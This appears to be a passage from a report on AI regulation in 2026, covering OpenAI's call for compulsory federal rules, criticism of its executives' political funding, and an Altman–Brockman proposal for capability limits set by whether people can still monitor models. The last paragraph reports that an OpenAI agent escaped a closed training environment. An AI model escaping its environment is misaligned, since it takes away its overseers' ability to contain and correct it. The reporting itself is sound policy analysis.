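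On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to pass compulsory rules before it adjourned. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the rules should require common tests, independent assessments and incident reports from the few companies at the frontier. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in what its models could do. He called for shared standards for when development must slow or stop, but did not ask for an agency that could refuse a licence.

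Some critics doubted OpenAI's sincerity. That April, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, had praised some of the company's policy ideas but pointed to its executives' role in Leading the Future, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Lehane was an important force behind Leading the Future, and Brockman was a major donor. A senator deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's support would reasonably consider what its leaders had funded, even though a company can support one kind of regulation and oppose another.

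Altman told Axios in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that when he first testified, he thought "Congress was going to do something." He blamed its inaction since then on the speed of the technology and the difficulty of regulating "the right things" without slowing innovation, and said that big changes seemed very hard to get through Congress. He did not mention that he and other executives had contributed by warning senators against prior approval in 2025.

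On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first limit according to whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

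This proposal would go further than S. 5616 in one respect, by restricting what a company builds, even for its own use, as well as what it releases. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Marcus had wanted in 2023. Altman's original plan included a government agency to enforce it, but the new one does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

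OpenAI had a practical reason to want its rivals bound by the same limits. In September one of its AI agents had escaped from a closed training environment. Constantin reported that OpenAI responded by suspending training and testing of its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". A company that stops alone loses ground to those that continue, and voluntary limits do not solve that problem unless every company trusts the others to keep them.
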